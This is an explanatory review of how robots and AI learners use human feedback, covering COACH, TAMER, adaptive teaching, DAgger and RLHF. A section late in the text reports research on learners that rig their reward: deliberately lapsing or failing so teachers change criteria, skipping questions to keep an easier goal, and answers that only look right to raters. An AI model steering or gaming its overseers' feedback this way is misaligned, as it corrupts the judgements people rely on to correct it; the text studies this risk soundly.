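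Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the comparison does not show which one suits people. COACH was the most adaptable of the three. The TAMER tested here was a simplified version, and its printed formula adds a fraction of every signal to an action's score instead of correcting a prediction. If the experiment used this formula as printed, the averaging problem would not arise, so TAMER's failures with advantage feedback must have another cause.

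The team then trained the TurtleBot to perform five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder. The trainer used a games controller to send +1, −1 or +4. The traces for +1 and −1 lost half their strength in about half a second. The trace for +4 took nearly four minutes to halve, so that reward could credit almost everything the robot had done in the session.

COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the other two, which the trainer had to build from parts. In one, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. By the time TAMER had learned to go to the cylinder, it had partly forgotten how to go to the ball. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole journey with +4. TAMER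 has no way to reward such a long stretch of behaviour.

To show why TAMER forgets, the researchers staged a case in which praising a behaviour made the robot abandon it. They taught the robot to stay still in front of the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward. One reward was much less than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so the program lowered that estimate until it fell below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

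The staged case is good evidence about the mechanism, and ignoring zeros would not have prevented the problem, because the reward was small but not zero. The wider comparison between COACH and TAMER is weaker evidence. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns, which COACH can use but TAMER cannot. The researchers call the results qualitative and report no success rates. An expert who knew TAMER's quirks and kept giving full praise for good behaviour might have had less trouble with it.

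A later version has the same limitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with a neural network and trained a character in the video game Minecraft from screen images. Two of the authors did the training. They needed fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task, and they gave less and less feedback as the character improved. The signals could only be −1, 0 or +1, so a single signal could no longer show the size of an improvement. A neural-network version of TAMER also learned to walk to a target, but on the harder task of patrolling the edge of a room, it sometimes lost what it had learned and never recovered. The COACH version also had lapses but almost always recovered from them.

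### COACH with other kinds of feedback

Real teachers may not give advantages. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed what COACH does with three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for each step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the teacher's target policy, and the advantage. They found a fault in the algorithm itself, unrelated to human psychology. COACH gives early and late updates in an attempt the same weight, so it behaves as if γ were 1 even when the task discounts future rewards.

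In an example from Shah and colleagues, a learner chooses between two directions. Going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10 a step later, while going right gives 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless of γ. They therefore proposed E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and keeps every earlier action in the trace at full strength. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, each for a different reason.

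With reward feedback, the trace credits every action with all the discounted reward that follows it, which on average equals Q. With 1-or-0 feedback, the largest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which a learner can reach only by matching the target policy every time. With advantage feedback, the trace also credits actions with the advantages of later ones. Under the current policy, those later advantages average to zero, so they add noise to the update but don't bias it.

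The paper's abstract suggests that the original COACH can fall short with all three kinds of feedback, but in the body Shah and colleagues accept MacGlashan's argument that it should converge with advantage feedback. The established failures therefore concern the other two kinds. The proof for 1-or-0 feedback also sums the ones over an endless run. In a task that ends at a goal, reaching the goal ends the feedback, so a learner that takes future feedback into account may circle instead, as Q-learning did with labels in MacGlashan's simulation. Shah and colleagues assumed consistent teachers throughout and tested their algorithms only with simulated ones.

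### Whether people give advantages

The advantage model predicts that an action the learner always takes should get feedback of about zero, whether the action is good or bad. But people scored the first step of the "alright" virtual dog's usual detour below zero (p < 0.01), so they do not seem to have treated a familiar mistake as neutral.

Feedback on good habits departs from the prediction in the other direction. In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people each trained one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved over the first five days and made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh. Praise for correct steps shrank, as the advantage model predicts, but it was still positive when the dog had nothing left to improve. On the last day, when the dog walked the six-step loop, 24 of the 37 people still gave it feedback that added up to a positive total.

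A mixture of the fixed label and the advantage would explain most of this. Let L(s, a) be a verdict on the action by an unchanging standard, and let w be the weight that a person gives it:

f = w · L(s, a) + (1 − w) · A(s, a)

The habitual detour has a negative L and an advantage of zero, so it scores below zero. The trained dog's correct step has a positive L and an advantage of zero, so it still earns some praise. For the formerly bad dog, the two terms have opposite signs, which fits its small positive average. The mixture does not explain why the lowest score did not go to the dog that had got worse, but that may have been chance. Neither paper fits such a mixture to its data.

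The mismatch is a smaller problem for COACH than for the claim that people give advantages as feedback. COACH only needs the differences in feedback between actions in the same situation to be right, and a uniformly severe teacher still gets them right. The dog experiment did not test whether people get these differences right. A test would need people who had all seen the same history to rate several different steps from the same square.

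A severe teacher can still slow COACH down. Negative feedback makes the learner's habitual action slightly less likely each time. The effect cancels only if the learner also tries the alternatives and the teacher is equally severe about those, and a learner with settled habits rarely tries them. If the feedback includes a fixed label, the convergence proof no longer applies, although COACH learned well in simulation from feedback consisting only of such labels.

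The teacher must also guess the learner's policy from what she sees. In Ho's second experiment, people judged the dog's general ability well, and their ratings after each day correlated at 0.93 with the ability written into the script. But this was a simple case, with a dog that improved steadily in a tiny garden. The formula also requires more than a general impression of ability, because the teacher must know the value of each action given what this learner will do next.

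If the teacher misjudges only V(s), how well the learner usually does from here, her feedback on every action shifts by the same amount, so the error cancels when the actions are compared. But if she misjudges what the learner will do after a particular action, she gets that action's Q value wrong, and the comparison is wrong too. For example, an owner who wrongly expects the dog to cut through the flowers after turning right will punish a good turn. People do misjudge how learners behave, so this second kind of error is a practical concern.

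Designers can make the policy easier to guess by having the learner always take its most probable action. Arumugam and colleagues did this with their character, although the theory calls for drawing actions at random, because a trainer cannot easily judge a character that keeps varying its behaviour. The trainer can then see the learner's first choice but not how close the second choice was.

### Unknown and mixed kinds of feedback

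Later methods handle some kinds of imperfect feedback. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) adds a filter that detects wrong labels before COACH learns from them. Given a small set of labels known to be correct, the method learned successfully with up to 40% of the feedback wrong. The paper leaves tests with human trainers, and with errors biased in one direction, to future work. Policy-dependent feedback has this bias because teachers withdraw praise as the learner improves, and a filter might discard feedback that reflects a teacher's higher standard.

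Another approach is to combine several kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained separate reward models on different kinds of simulated feedback and added errors to each. Descriptive feedback was comparatively robust to these errors. Moderate errors, particularly in corrections, sometimes improved the learner's final behaviour even though they made the reward model less accurate. *MAVRL* (2026) learns a single reward function from several kinds of feedback. No single kind was best in every task. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best attainable, demonstrations alone scored 95.0 in a grid with sparse rewards, while ratings were the best single kind for balancing a pole and scored 100.

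Both methods help when a developer has demonstrations, corrections and ratings and does not know which to rely on. They also aim to recover a reward that stays the same throughout training. If a teacher scores the same answer six in January and three in April because the learner has improved, such a method has to treat the difference as noise or as evidence about the reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open question whether other training methods also become unstable when they treat signals relative to a learner's competence as rewards.

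Old feedback is especially problematic when it was relative to what the learner was doing at the time. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes this problem in D-COACH, a separate algorithm from COACH in which a person tells a robot which way to change its action. "Further left" is good advice to a robot that is too far right, but it becomes bad advice once the robot has moved. D-COACH therefore keeps only recent corrections. The Minecraft version of COACH does reuse old feedback, and weights each stored action by how likely it is now relative to when the learner took it. This adjusts for changes in how often the learner takes the action, but a +1 given for an improvement stays a +1 after the improvement has become routine.

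A 2021 variant of D-COACH, which *From Action Labels to Sets* uses for comparison, trains a model to predict the person's correction from the situation and the robot's action. The program can then estimate what correction the robot's current action would get. A similar model for ratings would also need the learner's habits as an input. A developer could use it to estimate how a teacher would mark January's answer in April, but training it would require ratings of the same behaviour from people who had watched learners with different habits.

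## How teachers adapt to the learner they think they see

COACH and TAMER interpret feedback that a teacher has already given. Teachers also choose what to teach next, whether to explain or simply approve, and when to stop. Adaptive teaching means changing what or how one teaches in response to what the learner appears to know. It works as a loop:

1. The teacher observes what the learner does.
2. She infers what it has learned and what it is missing.
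3. She chooses a lesson, such as an example, a correction, an explanation or a mark.
4. She checks the learner's next attempt and starts again.

Suppose the council reviewer sees the assistant report a department's budget as money already spent. She infers that it confuses planned with actual spending, corrects its summary of a meeting where the two figures differ, and checks the next similar summary. If she is right, one well-chosen correction may teach the assistant as much as many random ones. If the assistant had merely copied a number from the wrong line, the correction teaches it little, and she might see a correct summary the following week and wrongly conclude that she has fixed the fault.

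People do seem to plan lessons roughly this way. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts people's comments on teaching robots into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, where a trigger is whatever in the robot's behaviour prompted the teacher to act. One person "would encourage shorter, more precise movements" because the robot had sometimes swung too far sideways, a comment that combines a trigger, an objective and a signal. Some people skipped the trigger and offered guidance before anything had gone wrong. The participants watched videos and then described how they would teach, so their comments show how people plan lessons, not whether the lessons work.

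### From explanation to praise

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people teach in their own words. In their study, 104 pairs, each with a teacher and a learner, played a game with ten levels. The learner had eight seconds per level to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. The teacher could see the values and sent chat messages after each level.

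The researchers sorted the messages into three kinds. Descriptive feedback gives a general fact, such as that yellow objects are bad. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job," judges what the learner just did. Imperative feedback names a better move, such as going to the top left corner. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of levels, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%.

Teachers relied more on description at first and moved towards evaluation as the learners' scores rose. Educational researchers call this scaffolding, where the teacher gives more support early on and withdraws it as the learner manages alone. A fixed habit of explaining first and praising later could produce the same trend. But descriptive feedback became more common again on the sixth level, where learners did badly, which counts against that explanation. The researchers did not vary the learners' success independently,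 so the layout of that level may also have prompted more description.

Sumers and colleagues tested whether live teaching helps the learner by having 148 other people each teach one of three computer programs. They also trained the same programs on recorded messages from the human pairs, which commented on somebody else's play. Live teaching had no significant advantage overall (p = 0.94), but its results improved relative to the recordings over successive levels (p = 0.02), as would be expected if teachers were responding to what each program had and had not learned. However, the two groups of teachers came from different recruitment sites, and the recorded teachers had been teaching people rather than programs.

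The switch to praise may not always suit the learner. Sumers and colleagues trained their best program on one kind of message at a time. It reached 58% of the highest possible score with descriptive feedback and 50% with evaluative feedback. A teacher who stops explaining because the learner looks competent may save herself effort but give the learner less information.

### Showing the teacher what the learner has learned

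A teacher who demonstrates a task usually cannot see what the robot has learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) gave the learner a way to show its current guess in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. They asked 87 people on Mechanical Turk to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the task first without a signal and then with one. With the signal, the character moved towards the bin it predicted for each object the person picked, and the object then went into the correct bin.

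The researchers also worked out what an ideal teacher would do. The learner divides its belief b(θ) among the possible sorting rules θ. When the teacher puts object s into bin a, the learner updates that belief:

b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

Here p(a | s, θ) is the probability that a teacher who follows rule θ would choose that bin. The ideal teacher tracks the learner's belief and picks the demonstration that will most raise the learner's expected accuracy.

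Suppose the learner starts out believing there is a 90% chance that the outer objects should be sorted by distance and a 10% chance that they should be sorted by shape. An object whose nearest bin also has the same shape teaches it almost nothing, because both rules put the object in that bin. An object that the rules put in different bins is far more useful. If the teacher's choice is nine times as likely under the shape rule, one demonstration raises that rule's probability from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. A teacher who doesn't know the learner's starting bias has less reason to look for such objects.

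Huang and colleagues tried three starting points:

| Learner's starting point | Effect of the signal on its final accuracy | Effect on the teacher's estimate of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| No preference among the rules | No difference | More accurate for both rings |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | Better | No significant change |
| No way to represent shape | Worse | More accurate for the outer ring |

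With the biased learner, people who saw its wrong guesses demonstrated more outer objects, and it learned better. Practice could also have helped, because the signal always came second, but it should then have helped the learner with no preference too. The learner that could not represent shape could not learn the outer rule. Teachers who saw it fail gave it more outer examples before they realised this, which probably made its model of the task worse. They could still tell from the signal that it would not learn the rule.

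A signal helps only if people understand it. In a second study, 17 students taught a PR2, a human-sized, two-armed robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted. The researchers did not explain the gaze. Nine students worked out that it was related to the robot's idea of the sorting rule, and the robot learned better from them when it used the signal. The others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from, and their teaching did not improve. The speed of the head movement was meant to show the robot's confidence in its prediction, but almost nobody noticed it.

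A teacher who can see the learner's current state must still predict how a lesson will change it. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether a preview of that change helps. The 749 people in their analysis trained virtual dogs on a row of four tiles, with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to head for the door from every tile, but it started next to the door. The teacher first had to get it to move away, by punishing moves to the right or rewarding moves to the left, and then teach it the opposite.

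Everyone saw the dog's current preferences on a display called a "brain scanner". Some people also saw a preview of how the preferences would change as they moved the feedback slider, before they committed to a mark. The preview did not significantly change how often people succeeded (p = 0.42). When they did succeed, they needed one or two fewer steps on average with the preview. With the kind of dog that people taught best, they needed 20.9 steps with the preview and 22.3 without it, while an optimal teaching program needed about 11. Even with that dog and the preview, people succeeded only 51% of the time. Because everyone could see the dog's current preferences, the experiment does not show how much seeing them helps.

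Chuang and colleagues also checked whether people had adapted their feedback over time. They took all the marks a person had given for each move on each tile, shuffled their order, and gave them to 1,000 simulated dogs per person. None of these dogs learned the whole task, so the timing of the marks mattered. The dogs' failure was nearly inevitable, because the task requires a teacher to encourage moves away from the door and later discourage them.

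Displays can also change how hard people work. In one experiment, 51 people had up to a week to train TAMER programs to play Tetris. Sixteen saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar graph of the lines cleared in each game, and 19 saw the game with a bar graph of the program's uncertainty.

| Display | Feedback compared with no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 927 |
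| Performance | About 1.7 times as much | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | About 3.9 times as much | 645 |

Both graphs clearly increased the amount of feedback, but their effects on learning are much less certain. Neither group's final score differed significantly from that of the people without a graph (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph).

Pointless key presses may explain the uncertainty group's low score, however. The graph showed high uncertainty when the board looked unlike those on which the program had received feedback. Any key press therefore lowered the uncertainty shown for similar boards, whether or not the judgement was right. When a simulation added random feedback to a quarter of the moves that people without a graph had left unmarked, the final scores fell close to those of the uncertainty group. Such key presses would thus be enough to cause the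 drop, though the simulation cannot show that people made them. A graph of uncertainty would be safer if only informative feedback could change it.

### Wrong ideas about how a robot learns

In an experiment by Chuang and colleagues, people did best at teaching a dog that reacted strongly to each mark and ignored future rewards (γ = 0). They succeeded less than a quarter of the time with dogs that gave future rewards a weight of γ = 0.9. The researchers proved that an ideal teacher would need the same number of steps for every dog, and concluded that people expect a learner to respond directly to the latest mark. Part of the gap may have come from the slider, which limited marks to between −1 and 1, whereas the proof allows rewards of any size.

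Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer about a learner just by watching it. They interviewed nine people and then ran a study with 34, who saw clips of two simulated robots from early, middle and late in training. One robot cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. The viewers judged progress well. Their estimates rose as the robots improved, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first but the other later overtook it.

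Their explanations were less reliable. One viewer thought the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants", but its program only stored a separate value for each action in each situation. In the interviews, someone inferred that a similar program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. The questions may have encouraged such answers because they were about the robot's goals and knowledge, and people often use words like these loosely.

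A teacher who took the quadrants literally might correct the robot in one corner of the room and expect the correction to carry over to the other three. That would be the wrong lesson for a program that stores separate values for each situation, because it would need the same correction in every corner. Hilpert and colleagues did not let anyone teach, so their study cannot show how often teachers would make this mistake or how quickly the robot's next attempt would reveal it.

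Teachers can also be wrong about whether a robot is learning at all. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching:

| Coupling | When the robot's program changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | A robot moves pallets with fixed navigation while a co-worker corrects it |
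| Singular | Once, after teaching has ended | A robot records every demonstration and trains on them afterwards |
| Iterative | At intervals during the session | A robot updates after each hallway it crosses |
| Step | Continuously | Every moment of the interaction changes the robot's program |
| Hybrid | At two or more rates | A robot adjusts its grip at once but its route map at the end of the day |

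Dallas and colleagues placed 20 published studies on this scale twice, once by how the robot really learned and once by how its learning would have looked to the teacher. Several robots with no coupling still moved their gaze or responded in ways that suggested learning. People adapted their demonstrations to these robots as usual, exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing, but this effort could not improve the robots. The review found no robot with true step coupling. The closest was one whose gaze made it look as though it was learning continuously when its program was not changing.

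Looking responsive can still help a learner. In one of the reviewed experiments, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but learned only after they had all ended. Its teachers cared more about giving varied examples than teachers of a robot that stayed put, and it performed better after training. The movement prompted people to supply the variety the robot needed.

The scale is more useful for planning experiments than for estimating how common such misunderstandings are. Dallas and colleagues drew their 20 studies from the reference list of a single article, and they judged what teachers perceived from how each robot displayed its updates, not by asking the teachers. Similar misunderstandings could arise with chatbots. A chatbot may follow a correction for the rest of a conversation without any change to its trained policy, and a labeller could easily conclude that it had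 learned the correction permanently.

### Learners that draw out more feedback

A learner's behaviour can affect how much feedback its teacher gives. After comparing teachers with critics, Knox and colleagues ran a second Tetris experiment to test whether a program could regain a trainer's attention by playing worse. They programmed it to become more likely to choose a placement it rated poorly when the trainer's recent feedback became less frequent, and they called this misbehaviour.

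The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. For 19 students, the program always chose the placement it rated highest. For 30, it played badly when their own feedback declined. For another 30, it played badly on a schedule taken from a different student's session. This third group let the researchers separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play in response to the student's own feedback.

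The amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, and the programs that never misbehaved learned better than both the responsive programs (p = 0.015) and those on a borrowed schedule (p = 0.024). The researchers had expected the responsive programs to get the most feedback and learn the most. All the programs played their best moves in the final tests, so the differences in performance reflect what they had learned, not the deliberate mistakes.

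The researchers found signs of increased feedback only among successful trainers, whose programs regularly cleared more than ten lines per game. They reasoned that a deliberate mistake stands out only if the program normally plays well. In this group, the 10 trainers with responsive programs gave feedback somewhat more often than the 16 whose programs never made deliberate mistakes, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Selecting trainers by their results also undoes the random assignment, because anyone who trained a good player despite its deliberate mistakes may have been unusually attentive from the start.

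Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the misbehaving programs learned less. Feedback on bad moves may have taught the programs to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which helps little in choosing the best. The program's simple model of feedback could even have become less accurate for good moves as it fitted more bad ones. Alternatively, frustrated students may have given worse feedback. The researchers propose separating these explanations by keeping the moves from each session but replacing the students' feedback with feedback from one fixed rule. If the programs still learned less, the moves would be the cause.

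### When a learner gains by steering its teacher

The Tetris program did not discover for itself that lapses might attract attention, but a learner that plans ahead could learn to lapse for that purpose if its training rewarded the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this risk for learners that pursue a goal while still learning what it is.

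The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Success as a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10, while success as a doctor is hard and brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and wants only the largest final reward, the child will ask the mother. The child then learns nothing about which career is right, because the choice of parent decides the answer.

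The child will even accept a certain loss of points to end up with the easier goal. If asking the mother takes away 1 point whatever the goal, the child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father gives 1. But asking her is worse under either fixed goal, since a banker would get 9 points instead of 10 and a doctor 0 instead of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. Making the process uninfluenceable is a stronger safeguard than making it unriggable. The goal then depends only on facts outside the learner's control, and asking questions only reveals it. This would be the case if the parents always agreed.

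A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black one, so the average goal is the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will choose to be rewarded for losing.

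A learner may also avoid finding out what its teacher wants. The researchers trained programs on a small grid where a program could ask a parent, collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each move reduced the score by 0.1. Until it asked, a program gave the banker's and the doctor's goals a weight of one half each. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program learned to skip the question and go straight to the money. This scored 4.9 by the program's own weighting (half of 10, less 0.1 for one move), but −0.1 by the parents' standard, under which fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

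Adaptive teaching can create this problem when the teacher's standard of success changes with the learner's behaviour. A learner can influence how she teaches, such as when she moves from explaining to praising, without changing her goal. But suppose the council reviewer gave up on accurate long summaries after repeated failures and began rewarding short ones. A learner that could foresee this and found short summaries easier would benefit from failing at the long ones.

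Marks for improvement can create a similar incentive even if the goal stays fixed. Suppose each mark equals the change in quality since the last attempt. A learner that goes from 0 to 10, back to 0 and up to 10 again gets +10, −10 and +10, for a total of 10, the same as if it had reached 10 once and stayed there. But if the teacher punishes declines only half as strongly as she praises improvements, the marks are +10, −5 and +10, for a total of 15. This is another positive reward cycle, because the learner gains 5 each time it gets worse and recovers.

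To exploit such a teacher, a learner must be trained to value future feedback and must be able to predict what changes that feedback, or discover it by chance. TAMER ignores later feedback, so it has no incentive to relapse deliberately. In the simplest form of RLHF, people finish judging before the learner starts to optimise, so the learner cannot change their judgements during that run. It can still learn answers that only look right to raters. The risk is greater when people keep giving feedback while the learner optimises for it. Armstrong and colleagues prove what an idealised learner would do and demonstrate it on a tiny grid, but they do not show that a system trained by people has steered its teachers in this way.

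They propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the learner's influence. They compare this to telling a program to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope had they never switched it on. The program can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what people would otherwise have written. In the grid experiment, the researchers fixed the goal as the answer the mother would give if the program followed a set route to her. When she was certain to say "banker", the corrected program went straight for the money and earned 9.9, while the ordinary one first walked over to ask her and earned 9.5.

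A human teacher can approximate this by writing down her criteria before she watches the learner, then adapting her lessons but not the criteria. That limits what the learner can gain by steering her, but it assumes she knew in advance what she wanted. People often keep a human teacher involved because she may notice a loophole nobody foresaw, and closing it can mean changing the criteria. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

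## On-policy and off-policy human data

A teacher can only correct or judge behaviour that she sees, so the source of that behaviour limits what the learner can learn from her. The problem is clearest in imitation learning, in which a learner copies recorded demonstrations. A skilled teacher rarely makes serious mistakes, so her recordings contain few examples of how to recover from the ones that an imperfect learner will make.

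### How small errors compound

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human expert. The track floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off. More demonstration laps did not reduce the falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not help the program learn to recover from its own mistakes.

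In another of their games, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right up against one, because the expert had never had to jump from that position.

The harm can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the chance that the learner's action differs from the teacher's, measured in the situations that the teacher visits. If the task has T steps and each costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost J(π) and the teacher's total cost J(π*) satisfy

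J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Roughly speaking, the learner can slip at any of the T steps, and each slip can spoil up to T steps.

Take an error rate of 1% over 100 steps. If errors did not compound, the learner would make one mistake on average. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so it does not rule out a mistake at every step. Real cases are milder. If one slip made every later step wrong, the average would be about 37 mistakes. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as an input to the next. The expected number of mistakes is

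T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to 28.7 here. It is below 37 because the formula fits a case in which a second slip cancels the first.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed to fix this. The teacher labels the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the program records each situation together with her action.
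2. The program trains a policy to copy her.
3. That policy performs the task, and the program records the situations it reaches.
4. The teacher gives the action that she would have taken in each of those situations.
5. The program adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 3.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy does best in a test. The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u:

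J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and ε_N is the error of the single policy that best copies the teacher across all the situations collected in N rounds.

With ε_N at 1% and 100 steps, the middle term is u × 100 × 0.01 = u. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the teacher, u is at most 1, so this term is at most one mistake, compared with 100 for plain imitation. If a wrong action takes five costly steps to repair, the term is about 5. If nobody can repair it, u can be as high as 100, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.

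The guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, with unlimited practice for the learner in each round. If the learner gets only a few practice runs per round, the number of rounds must grow with u²T² instead. The training loss must also be strongly convex, which rules out most neural networks. Plain imitation's 1% error rate is measured in the teacher's situations, while DAgger's is measured in the learner's, which may be harder to get right.

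DAgger worked well in the kart game. In each round the kart drove one lap, which produced about 1,000 images, and a human expert supplied the correct steering for each image. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The experiment did not check whether the expert's advice changed as the kart improved. But such a change is less likely with steering angles than with marks out of seven, because a steering angle describes what to do, not how good the learner was.

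### Labelling after the fact

DAgger needs a teacher who can name the right action without taking it. People normally steer by watching how the vehicle responds and adjusting, but someone who labels a recording never sees what her correction would have done.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested how much this matters. They call ordinary demonstrations human-centric and DAgger's labelling of the robot's own runs robot-centric. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, and the order of these two tasks varied between students. To label a run, students watched it at half speed and used a mouse to mark how the arm should have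 moved.

Robots that learned only from demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for robots that learned from the first 20 demonstrations and the 40 labelled runs.

The researchers suspected two causes. A half-trained robot gets into awkward positions and may have to back up or turn sharply to escape, which is harder to learn than the smooth pushes in a demonstration. The students' labels were also unreliable. Five of them gave five more demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own movements in the labelling tool. The correlation between the demonstrated movements and the labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. So the same person gave different instructions for the same situation depending on whether she was driving the robot. Because the difference came from how she gave the instructions and not from the robot's policy,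 this isn't policy-dependent feedback.

The study had ten people and one labelling tool, so it is weak evidence against using data from the robot's own runs. A better tool might close the gap. The study is stronger evidence that the perfect labeller DAgger assumes is a poor model of a person labelling with a mouse.

Laskey and colleagues also question how much a capable learner needs DAgger. They ran both methods on 100 random grid worlds, with a program as the teacher. DAgger did clearly better when the learner was a simple linear classifier that could not fully represent the teacher's policy. When the learner was a deep decision tree that could represent it, the two methods did equally well, because a learner that copies its teacher almost perfectly makes few errors that can compound. The methods still did equally well when 30% of the labels were replaced with random ones.

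They also prove that robot-centric data can leave a learner permanently stuck. In a simplified version of their example, a robot makes three turns but can only learn "always left" or "always right". Three times in four, the teacher demonstrates left, left, left. Otherwise, bad luck after the first turn puts her on the other side of the map, and she demonstrates left, right, right. "Always left" is the better policy, but the robot adopts whichever turn is more common in its data.

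If the robot starts from one demonstration, there is a 25% chance that the demonstration leads it to always turn right. The teacher then labels every one of its runs left, right, right. Each run adds two labels for right and one for left, so the robot keeps turning right. Further demonstrations by the teacher would have corrected this. Starting with three demonstrations cuts the risk to 1 in 64. The proof doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because always turning right is the best available policy for the situations that the robot has collected.

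### Taking over the controls

The teacher can also watch the learner live, take the controls when she dislikes where it is heading, steer it back and let go. Roboticists often call such methods human-gated. Her corrections start from situations the learner created, as in DAgger, but she can see how the robot responds to each correction, as in a demonstration. With a real robot, she may also prevent a crash.

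DAgger has an optional feature that resembles this, except that control switches at random. At each step of a practice run, the program uses the teacher's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. In the Mario game, halving β each round carried Mario slightly further than giving the learner full control after the first round (3,030 units against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 units long). Ross and colleagues think that the unaided learner filled its early data with near-identical pictures of Mario stuck in one place, whereas the planner sometimes freed him to reach new places. Mixed control doesn't work when the teacher labels slowed-down recordings, because it requires her to act in real time.

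When a program learns from human takeovers and counts the steps where the teacher did nothing as approved, it is safer to discard the steps from the last second before each takeover. A teacher who needs half a second to react to a robot like the TurtleBot lets about 15 bad decisions through before she takes over. Counting those as approved would teach the robot the drift she stepped in to stop.

Her threshold for taking over can also change. After twenty clean laps, she may let the kart drift closer to the edge than she did on the first. The program then gets fewer corrections, and they start from worse positions, even if the kart drifts as often as before. A developer who measures progress by counting takeovers could mistake her growing trust for improvement in the program.

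### Comparisons collected during training

In RLHF, the teacher doesn't have to say what the learner should have done, but the learner can still start behaving in ways that nobody has judged, where the reward model is unreliable.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared two feedback schedules. In the online version, the program requested comparisons of the learner's clips throughout training. In the offline version, it requested them all at the beginning. In Pong, the offline version sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless volleys of the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the learner encountered different situations as it trained. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so early clips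 probably showed far more about losing than about winning.

The council reviewer's January marks would have a similar gap. A reward model trained only on them would penalize invented votes, but it could not guide the assistant well in April because it would have been trained on few accurate summaries with clumsy prose.

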